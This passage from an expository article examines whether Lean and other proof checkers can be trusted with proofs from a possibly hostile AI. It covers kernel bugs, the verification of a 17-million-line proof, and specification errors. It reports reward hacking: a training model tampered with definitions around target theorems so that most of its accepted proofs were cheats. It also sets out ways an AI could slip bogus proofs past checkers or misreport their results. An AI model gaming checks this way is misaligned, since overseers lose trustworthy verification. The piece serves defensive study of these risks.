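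The sandbox must also close every loophole except withholding and timing, but any working computer gives off heat and radio waves, and nobody can be sure what a superintelligence could do with them. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a precursor of the oracle proposals, proposes closing this gap with homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to run a program while the program and its data stay encrypted. If the AI could affect the outside world in any detectable way, somebody could use the effect to tell its encrypted computation from that of a harmless program, and so break the encryption. The checker also runs on encrypted data, and the operators decrypt only its one-bit verdict.

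This protection depends on an unproved assumption about how hard certain mathematical problems are, and on keeping the decryption key out of the AI's reach. The methods known in 2010 were also extremely slow. Christiano trusted the box but thought the test inside it was weak. Originally, the AI was supposed to rewrite itself into a provably friendly AI, which the checker would verify and release. One critic thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence but unable to build a friendly one themselves. Christiano replied that people might only need a formal language for stating what "friendly" means, since the superintelligence could then look for the proof, but he admitted that stating it might be as hard as the original problem.

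## Whether proof checkers stay sound when AI searches for their flaws

The packet filters, the gatekeeper and the IP-oracle would all fail if the checker accepted a bogus proof. Joachim Breitner, who helps develop Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years people found very few bugs that could let a false theorem through. But most Lean users in those years wanted their proofs to be right. An AI that tries to get a proof accepted whether or not it is right tests the checker much harder.

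### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a false statement past the checker. A person who made ten attempts a day would need about 190 years for an even chance of success. An AI that made a million attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000), and with ten million attempts it would almost certainly succeed. These numbers and the next ones are illustrative, because nobody knows the real rates.

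Accepted proofs are least reliable for hard theorems. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false. If it is false, each attempt has a 1 in 10 million chance of getting a bogus proof accepted. If it is true, each attempt has a 1 in a million chance of finding a real proof. Acceptance is then ten times as likely for a true statement, so an accepted theorem is true with probability 10/11, or about 91%. For a harder theorem, the chance of finding a real proof might be only 1 in 100 million per attempt. If the chance of getting a bogus proof accepted stays the same, an accepted theorem is then true with probability 1/11, or about 9%.

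This calculation counts bogus proofs only when the statement is false, but a flaw in a kernel will usually let through bogus proofs of true statements too. Counting those hardly changes the first figure but raises the second to about 52%, which is little better than the even odds people started with, and only about one in 21 accepted proofs would be real. The problems people most want a powerful AI to solve are likely to be the hard ones.

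A kernel normally gives the same verdict on the same proof every time, so repeated lucky draws are a crude model of attempts to fool it. No number of attempts will fool a kernel that has no flaw, but once the AI finds a flaw, every later attempt can succeed. Limiting how many proofs the AI may submit doesn't help much, because Lean's kernel is open source. An AI that can run programs can test bogus proofs on its own copy and submit only the one that works.

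A second checker helps, but less than you would expect from multiplying the two error rates. If each checker let through 1 bogus proof in 10 million and their flaws were unrelated, a bogus proof would get past both about once in 100 trillion attempts. But an AI that knows a flaw in each checker can build a single proof that exploits both.

### An early test

In March 2026 Stérin tested how well an AI could find flaws in several proof checkers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, looked for proofs of False, a statement that can never be true.

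Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker, and one in lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro is writing in Lean itself. The tips for Rocq were more precise than the others, so the results don't show that Rocq is less sound than Lean. Being small is not enough to protect a checker, since nanoda is smaller than Lean's official kernel and still had flaws.

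The clean result for Lean's official kernel didn't mean much for long. People using newer models found several errors in it that summer.

### The Lean errors of 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release note, *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), a malicious program could use the error to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process. A program running there already has cruder ways to fake a proof. The error did not affect people who followed the official advice to use comparator, which exports a suspicious proof and checks it elsewhere.

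Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture, which has been open for nearly a century, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

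De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the bogus proof exploited a different error in each checker. For some complicated data types, Lean's kernel builds a helper type, and in doing so it dropped part of the original definition without checking it. Nanoda checked that part, but the old version had an unrelated bug that made it accept an expression it should have rejected. The proof put that expression in the part that Lean's kernel dropped.

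On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the error. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, though by then the disproof had been public for three days. Nanoda's developer had fixed its gap a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

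This error was more serious than Hulin's because it could also get a bogus proof past comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Lean4lean had copied this part of the official kernel and had the same error. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists a dozen changes to fix or strengthen the kernel. Five of them corrected soundness errors, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. Two of the five had affected people who relied on comparator without a second checker.

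Later that month Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which OpenAI's internal models had found.

- **Remembered comparisons.** The kernel kept a record of which expressions it had found to be equal. If A matched B and B matched C, it concluded that A matched C, even where comparing A with C directly would have failed. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this. Nanoda caught both.
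- **A faulty test.** The kernel sometimes failed to reject a malformed expression when it tested whether something was a proposition. Nanoda accepted this bogus proof too.
- **Memory.** On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could make one of Lean's internal counters overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Checkers that don't use Lean's own runtime software were safe.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three exploits needed specially constructed input, so they are no reason to doubt theorems that people proved in the ordinary way. They matter when Lean checks proofs from an untrusted source, which could be a capable AI.

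These cases also show how much a second checker helps. Rerunning the same kernel would not have caught the first error. *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a test page for Lean checkers, reports that affected kernels repeated the mistake when they rechecked the exported proof, whereas kernels that worked out the relevant rule for themselves rejected it. Nanoda would have stopped only two of Selsam's three attacks. An up-to-date nanoda would now reject the Collatz disproof, and de Moura concludes that independent checking still works as long as users keep both checkers current. However, updating the checkers protects users only from flaws that somebody has already found and reported.

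### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

An attacker doesn't always need a flaw in the kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, about a bogus proof only a few lines long. The company's staff had found the underlying problem while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of reviewing code.

Lean can evaluate a program by following its logical definition step by step, or by compiling and running it, which is faster. The two methods disagreed on one function that cuts a piece out of a text. If a user asked for a piece starting at an enormously distant position, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled program returned the whole original text. Together, these results give a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

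The kernel was not at fault. When a proof relies on a compiled program, Lean records this as an extra axiom, an assumption that nobody has proved. Anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem would have seen it, even though the proof had a tick beside it. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report, and the disagreement was gone five days after the report.

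Accepting compiled results adds the compiler to the trusted base, and a compiler is far larger than a kernel. A mathematician exploring an idea may reasonably accept that risk to save time, but a checker used on proofs from a hostile AI should reject any proof that depends on compiled results.

### Whether the kernel does too much

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case with *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that Lean's designers put too much into its kernel, though he acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

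The main example is inductive types, which are types of data built up in steps. A list is either empty or an entry followed by a shorter list. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for creating such types and reasoning about them, and these rules can get complicated when one type appears inside another. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant in the same tradition as Isabelle, has no such rules. Instead, ordinary code outside the kernel builds each new type from simpler parts and proves that it behaves correctly. A mistake in that code may make the construction fail, but it can't produce a false theorem.

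The events of 2026 give Paulson's criticism a good deal of support. The Collatz disproof and both exploits based on remembered comparisons took advantage of the rules for inductive types. In August, Breitner released a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves as it should. The tool catches both remembered-comparison exploits, which suggests that Lean could move much of the work out of its kernel.

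A smaller set of rules can make stored proofs longer, though. A reader on Hacker News pointed out that HOL Light only has to deliver theorems, while other systems also keep the proofs, which must not become impractically long. If code outside the kernel has to justify every new type from simpler parts, those justifications become part of the stored proof. Longer proofs are a disadvantage when several independent programs have to check an untrusted AI's work. A smaller set of rules also wouldn't have prevented the memory error, which came from the software underneath the kernel.

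De Moura and Breitner both say that the Collatz error was a programming mistake and that Lean's logic was sound. If they are right, a proof that the kernel's program follows the logic would have exposed the mistake. Lean has included a kernel with such a proof since October, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

### Whether AI has cheated without being asked

In every case so far, somebody seems to have been looking for flaws on purpose. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to, and that the apparent exceptions were publicity stunts. The Collatz disproof fits this description, since a commenter on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) says Kumar published it as part of the launch of a company that uses a rival, verified proof checker.

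That post leaves it less clear how OpenAI found the errors it reported. Max, who co-wrote the post and gives no other name, says OpenAI's staff may have gone looking for all of them, or some may have turned up through reward hacking, in which a model in training tries to get a reward without doing the task. Lean's developers describe the three August errors as the result of adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search.

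Clearer evidence comes from the training of AI systems that write proofs. These systems usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Here the model earns a reward when the proof checker accepts its proof.

An early case involved DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in April 2025. In the Zulip Chat Archive thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), Lean users found that two example proofs in DeepSeek's paper and one of its published solutions were incomplete. All three used a command that searches Lean's library for a useful theorem. When the search fails, the command can fill the gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and DeepSeek's checks had missed this.

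Jason Rute, a researcher in the thread, first wrote that an AI had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean, because Lean's command for listing axioms also failed to show the gap in one of the proofs. Patrick Massot disagreed, saying the main fault was in DeepSeek's system, which had not made sure that Lean's kernel accepted the proofs. Thomas Zhu thought the two faults had coincided by chance, since DeepSeek's team probably didn't use the axiom list. Rute then apologized for being too sensationalist.

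The kernel never accepted an invalid proof, and only one of the published solutions to the benchmark was affected. But Rute later wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that, according to DeepSeek's own paper, the same suspicious pattern was common in a smaller version of the model. Zhu observed that a model in training has to find such a trick by chance only once for the reward to reinforce it.

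*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes this happening on a larger scale. The Chinese company Meituan was training an AI to write Lean proofs, and around the 80th training step the share of proofs that passed jumped. Meituan's LongCat team investigated and found that the model was cheating.

Their system checked that Lean processed the file without errors and that the target theorem was unchanged. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, including definitions and commands that affect what the theorem means or how Lean reads it. The team wrote a stricter check for such tampering and retrained the model from step 80 with it. They then gave 1,024 problems to both the model that had learned to cheat and the retrained one.

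| Proofs that passed, out of 1,024 | Cheating model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean reports no errors | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The stricter check also finds no cheating | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The stricter check rejected 713 (71%) of the cheating model's 999 accepted proofs, although the model had solved nearly every problem by the old standard. That left it with 286 valid proofs, far fewer than the retrained model's 499. Retraining did not end the problem, since 203 of the retrained model's 702 proofs also failed. The search-pressure calculation treated attempts as independent, which is too optimistic for this kind of training because each success makes the next one more likely.

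Breitner's remark is still correct if it is about bugs in Lean's kernel, since neither DeepSeek's model nor Meituan's is known to have used one. But these models didn't need one, because the checks around the kernel were easier to get past. Meituan's model cheated without being asked, and training rewarded the cheating until it became the model's usual method. As developers close the easier routes, finding a flaw in the kernel becomes relatively more rewarding. The summer's discoveries show that current models can find such flaws when people ask them to, and an argument that has to hold for a hostile AI can't assume that it won't look for them.

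People also have to run the checks they already have. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, explains that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. It reports that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's collection.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

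Max and his co-author Thomas, who reviews code for Lean's mathematical library, have bet $256 on how bad this will get. Max wins if, within a year of their September 2026 post, someone publishes a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to be found even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine the proof. The flaw may be an exploit or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem.

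Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He also worries that a model that learns through such training to get past both the kernel and the systems that monitor it could probably fool many people too.

Thomas expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but doubts that a bogus proof would survive expert attention for long. Exploits tend to be fragile. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. An exported proof is also a data file that can't run code, so experts can safely take it apart and examine it in many ways.

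This is a good argument about short proofs. It fits the Collatz case, where the report of the bug came three days after publication, but anyone who reviewed the proof could see the cheat. Thomas is much less confident about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since an AI can now write 100 million lines and no group of experts could read them all.

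## What it took to accept a 17-million-line proof written by AI

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Apart from a four-page note, it was all Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers counted about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge and Claude also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Alpöge admitted to not having mastered large parts of the argument, and two days after the release nobody could explain it from beginning to end.

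Experts therefore could not vouch for the proof by reading it, and its conclusion gave them no reason to doubt it. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture looks suspicious straight away, but most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a bogus proof would have looked as plausible as a real one. Yet a day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, expressed "full confidence" in the proof, based almost entirely on running programs.

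### The checks

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks and when each one finished. All times here are in UTC on 20 November.

The code first had to compile, and by 16:43 all 175,187 modules, as Lean calls its files, had done so without an error. This rules out missing files and failed proofs, but not cheating, because a Lean file can run its own code while it compiles. That code might, for example, tamper with Mathlib, on which the whole proof depends. Sutherland therefore confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

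The next check was for hidden assumptions. Alpöge's code has five main theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four others, including its counterpart for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Lean listed the axioms that the five theorems depend on, and the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom should have appeared if the proof had used "sorry" to fill a gap or relied on the result of a compiled program.

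That list is reliable only if Lean's records are, and malicious code can add a theorem to the records without the kernel checking it. A program called leanchecker therefore rechecked every module with the official kernel. It finished at about 18:17 with no rejections. This check was especially important because, as Maier reports, some of the code skips the tests that Lean normally runs before a proof reaches the kernel.

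The proof then had to be separated from the code that produced it. An export tool wrote every definition, theorem and proof to a 61.6-gigabyte data file, leaving behind any malicious code in the original. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. One of these builds ran in a sandbox with no network connection.

Having many people repeat the work matters because proofs of this size need large computers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalls on Xena that an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that Anthropic then gave temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This is sensible between colleagues, but somebody checking a hostile AI's work shouldn't use a computer that the AI's developer controls.

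Independent checkers then read the exported file, in case the official kernel had a flaw. Nanoda accepted it at 19:05, after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, a newer checker with its own proof of soundness, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations at 21:19, after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean checked the compiled modules instead and finished at about 21:55. Five modules had hit its step limit, but they passed once Sutherland raised it.

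In one apparent failure, the versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one of the data types in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported that type and accepted the proof, and con-ron had also accepted it by 22 November.

All this showed that the file's proofs were valid. To make sure that they proved the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems without proofs. Comparator and a similar mode of con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorems matched these statements exactly. The main statement uses a definition already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.

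The communities accepted the proof before every check had finished. On the morning of 22 November, the official kernel was still working through the exported file on a single thread, and comparator's full run, which Buzzard was waiting for, was also incomplete. This haste was defensible because the official kernel had already replayed every module, and comparator had completed a full run on a proof of Robin's inequality, a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis, that incorporated Alpöge's proof. But a new theorem in a journal harms nobody if it turns out to be wrong. If the output were a program to control a power station, the station's operators should wait for the last check.

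### Several checkers against one adversary

Suppose two checkers each accept 1% of bogus proofs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 0.01% of bogus proofs. But if half of each checker's mistakes come from a misunderstanding their programmers share, both will accept at least 0.5%, or 50 times as many.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers, gives some idea of how often different checkers make the same mistake. According to the Zulip Chat Archive, it had five checkers in February 2026. By late November it had 36, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The Arena runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

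Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one. The names of the six suggest only four separate projects, but even programmers who work separately seem to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Here the mistakes were in handling nested data types, where Lean's official kernel had also gone wrong in July.

Counting checkers can therefore be misleading. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation", because Mario Carneiro derived it from the official kernel. A proof accepted by lean4lean and the official kernel therefore has weaker evidence behind it than one accepted by nanoda and the official kernel.

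Percentages also matter less against a hostile generator, which can search for a single proof that exploits a flaw in every checker. The Collatz disproof exploited flaws in two checkers. Because one proof has to exploit all the flaws together, each additional checker makes such a proof harder to find, but nobody knows how much harder.

Lean now has a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others. De Moura explains that the command also runs a special build of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. One of the August attacks worked by corrupting the kernel's memory. If the kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a fault, and Lean's developers ask users to report the disagreement.

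### Keeping the statement out of the AI's hands

Comparator takes the theorem statement from a person, because more checkers would not help if the AI could choose what they check. The person also lists the axioms that the proof may use, so the AI can't add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude had to supply only proofs, but the same method works when the AI must also supply an object. In an example from Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a person asks for a number called "large" and a proof that it is greater than 37. The AI may submit 38 or any other whole number above 37. Comparator checks that the answer is a whole number and that the proof is about the person's inequality.

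A generator could submit a tank controller in the same way. People would leave the controller blank and write the theorem that it never lets the level exceed 100. The generator would fill in the controller and prove the theorem. It could not change the theorem, but it could submit any controller that satisfies it, including one that always leaves the drain open.

### Proving that a checker is sound

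Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* lists three ways to protect a proof assistant from mistakes: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing works best on frequent, minor errors. Soundness errors are rare and tend to occur where the developer didn't think to look, so tests are likely to miss them. Nobody ever reported a soundness error in Lean 3's kernel, but Lean 4's kernel added features such as fast arithmetic on large numbers and support for nested types, which introduced errors.

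Carneiro began lean4lean partly to fully verify a checker. The project sets out the rules of Lean's logic in Lean itself and aims to prove that the checker follows them. This work had already exposed one soundness error in the official kernel. But the verification did not yet cover inductive types, so it missed the July error that lean4lean shared with the official kernel. De Moura says that completing the verification of inductive types would have revealed that error.

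Breitner did not want to wait. The kernel errors were a hot topic in July 2026, and Breitner, on leave before the birth of a child, had time to experiment. On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simple form of set theory. Whenever it simplified an expression, it would also have to prove that the original and the result stood for the same set. This would show that the checker was right about each proof it accepted, but not that it was right in general.

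After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use and Breitner abandoned it. Con-leche instead relies on a single proof, done in advance, that covers every file it might read, so it needs no new proof for each one. Claude wrote both Con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's October release included both.

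The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to a member of the set. Since Lean treats propositions as types and proofs as their objects, a proof of False would correspond to a member of the set for False, which is empty. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of False, as long as the set theory is consistent and the computer runs the program as written.

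A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the software that supports Lean programs as they run, could still make con-leche give the wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's method. The two programs share the same logic by design, so con-ron adds little protection against a mistake in that logic, but the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both.

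The Arena's results show how these checkers compare. A checker that declines a test gives no verdict, which is inconvenient but safe.

| Checker | Language | Proof of soundness | Result on 97 invalid proofs | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | None | Rejected all | 33.7 minutes |
| Nanoda | Rust | None | Rejected all | 16.0 minutes |
| Lean4lean | Lean | Partial | Rejected all | 40.3 minutes |
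| Con-leche | Lean | Complete, relative to set theory | Rejected 94, declined 3 | 17.0 minutes |
| Con-ron | Rust | Follows con-leche's method | Rejected 94, declined 3 | 9.6 minutes |

Lean4lean also wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs. Its verification is still worth finishing, because it resembles the official kernel so closely that people would also learn a good deal about the kernel most of them use. In October, de Moura expected this to take a few more months. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI had completed the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

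### What people still have to trust

Con-leche's soundness proof in Lean assumes that set theory is consistent, and better programming can't remove this assumption. If con-leche accepts everything that Lean's logic can prove, then an unconditional proof in Lean that con-leche never accepts a contradiction would also prove that Lean is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

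Gödel's result still allows a system to prove that a weaker one is consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) uses a restricted form of Lean's logic to prove that ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice, is consistent. But proving that Lean's full logic is consistent requires assuming something that Lean can't prove.

Trusting Lean's logic requires fairly modest assumptions by the standards of set theory. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro showed that the logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent together with an axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that the two systems have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers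 and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts the set theory, including the axiom, therefore takes on no extra risk by accepting what Lean's logic proves about numbers.

A superintelligent generator might conceivably find a contradiction in set theory that people have missed. It could then prove anything, and no number of checkers for the same logic would catch the problem, because each proof would follow the rules. Decades of work with these axioms have revealed no sign of a contradiction, but that doesn't prove there isn't one.

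Accepting the proof also means trusting the hardware that checks it. Sutherland published the exported file with a digital fingerprint, so anyone can confirm they have the same file. Checking it with con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes on a large machine. People can therefore repeat the check on different computers, which makes a random fault in one unlikely to mislead everybody. A flaw common to all the machines could still do so, but only if a generator built a proof to exploit it.

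Repeating the checks will become harder as proofs grow. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The present method, which exports everything and checks it from the beginning, won't work at that scale. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed. Until they succeed, fewer people may independently check the largest proofs than smaller ones.

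People also have to read the statement correctly. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to read a few lines and the Mathlib definitions behind them. They need to read Con-leche's soundness theorem just as carefully, because a proof of the wrong theorem wouldn't establish anything useful about the checker.

### When the same AI writes the proof and the checker

Claude helped find the Riemann proof and wrote con-leche. Sutherland also ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If Claude were hostile, it might hide a flaw in con-leche, exploit it in the proof and then report that every check had passed.

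The evidence for the Riemann proof doesn't depend on Claude being honest. The official kernel, which people wrote long before the proof existed, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, both accepted the proof. Sutherland published log files along with the data, and other volunteers repeated the work on their own machines. Con-leche strengthened the evidence, which would have been good without it.

Relying on con-leche alone would be riskier. An AI wrote its soundness proof, and the official kernel checked it. Claude could have exploited a flaw in that kernel to get a bogus soundness proof accepted, in which case con-leche could contain any error. Checking the soundness proof with several kernels reduces this risk. One of the Arena's tests is an export of con-leche's own code, presumably including the soundness proof, and the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept it.

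People must also make sure the theorem covers the whole program they run. An AI could write a sound method for checking proofs and put it inside a program that reads the file incorrectly or prints "accepted" regardless of the result. Somebody has to inspect any part the theorem leaves out, as they would inspect an ordinary checker.

With those precautions, letting an AI write the checker has an advantage, because checkers need frequent changes. Lean's developers are simplifying the official kernel, and con-leche needed new code before it could read the Riemann proof. Somebody who hurries to support a new feature in an ordinary checker may add a flaw. Each change to con-leche requires a repair to its soundness proof, and Breitner is making these repairs as the official kernel changes.

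## Who checks that the right statement was proved

A Lean statement can look like Fermat's Last Theorem and still be false. Kevin Buzzard gives a one-line example on Xena: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

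This mistake would do little harm, because a sound kernel would reject every proof of the line. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. If the line were about positive numbers but covered only n = 4, Fermat's argument would prove it. Every sound checker would accept that proof, and a careless reader might think that Lean had confirmed the whole theorem. More checkers wouldn't help, because none can compare the statement with what people meant by it.

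### Statements that take thousands of lines

A mathematician who knows Lean would soon notice the problem with zero. Other statements are much harder to read, because every term in them needs a formal definition, and somebody has to write the ones that Mathlib lacks. In November 2026 Buzzard pointed to a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. The statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

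Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem lists every such group: a few infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a proof of the theorem in Lean. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines are definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

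Buzzard considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list. The theorem would be false, and Axiom's system should not have been able to prove it. The proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but not against mistakes that make it too weak. If a definition were loose enough to fit every finite group, the theorem would be trivial to prove. Axiom had no reason to want that, but a hostile AI writing its own safety specification would have reason to make it too weak.

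Sometimes the formal theorem is different from the one in the paper. OpenAI's October 2026 collection included 290 theorems with Lean code, and Buzzard says that for about 38 of them (13%) the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but anyone who heard that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily conclude that a computer had checked the conjecture's proof.

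### What the proofs about lean-zip left out

Software is harder to specify than a single theorem, because people expect many things of a program and rarely write them all down. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. This theorem alone would not rule out a program that returned its input unchanged.

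*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent attack what remained. The agent mostly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive for a compression program. It did find two faults outside that code.

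The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had written a specification for that part. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. Lean-zip accepted this figure, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime software. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number it can represent, the total overflows and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes for data that may be far longer, and the excess overwrites other parts of memory. Every version of Lean 4 until then had this fault. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so every proof about lean-zip assumed that it worked.

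### The dispute over verified cryptography

A more heated argument about the limits of proofs began in February 2026 over libcrux, a cryptographic library. Its developer, Cryspen, had verified parts of it in the proof language F*, but in late 2025 it turned out to give wrong results on certain platforms. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reported further vulnerabilities in Cryspen's code and asked whether specialists in formal verification habitually promised too much. One of the new bugs was a counter that could wrap around to zero, making the software reuse a number that is safe to use only once. With one common cipher, this could let an attacker read messages.

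Cryspen's co-founder replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that proofs cover only the verified modules, that the recent bugs were in unverified code, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan also described nine years of experience with HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Most of its bugs had been in a small amount of unverified code that connects it to particular platforms. But twice the developers had found that the specification was wrong and had to change the code and proofs.

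Symbolic Software then searched the verified part of libcrux, and its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports three errors there. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard way to agree on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One of ML-KEM's steps multiplies a number x by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round, programmers add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder. The specification added 1664, which is about half of 3329, instead of half of 2^d. With d = 4, 1 became 312 instead of 208, and 0 became 104 instead of staying 0. The other specification error was a missing step in encryption. The third error was a false lemma, according to which numbers that can be as large as 4095 are always 0 or 1.

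The program that people ran got both ML-KEM calculations right, but the specification computed something different. No sound checker could therefore have accepted a proof that the two matched, and trying to finish one would have exposed the error. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that a complete proof would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. The errors survived because the default settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them. Cryspen's documentation listed some of these modules as fully verified.

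The proof would have been a useful test here because the program and the specification contained different mistakes. If one AI writes both, it can make the same mistake in each, and the proof will still succeed.

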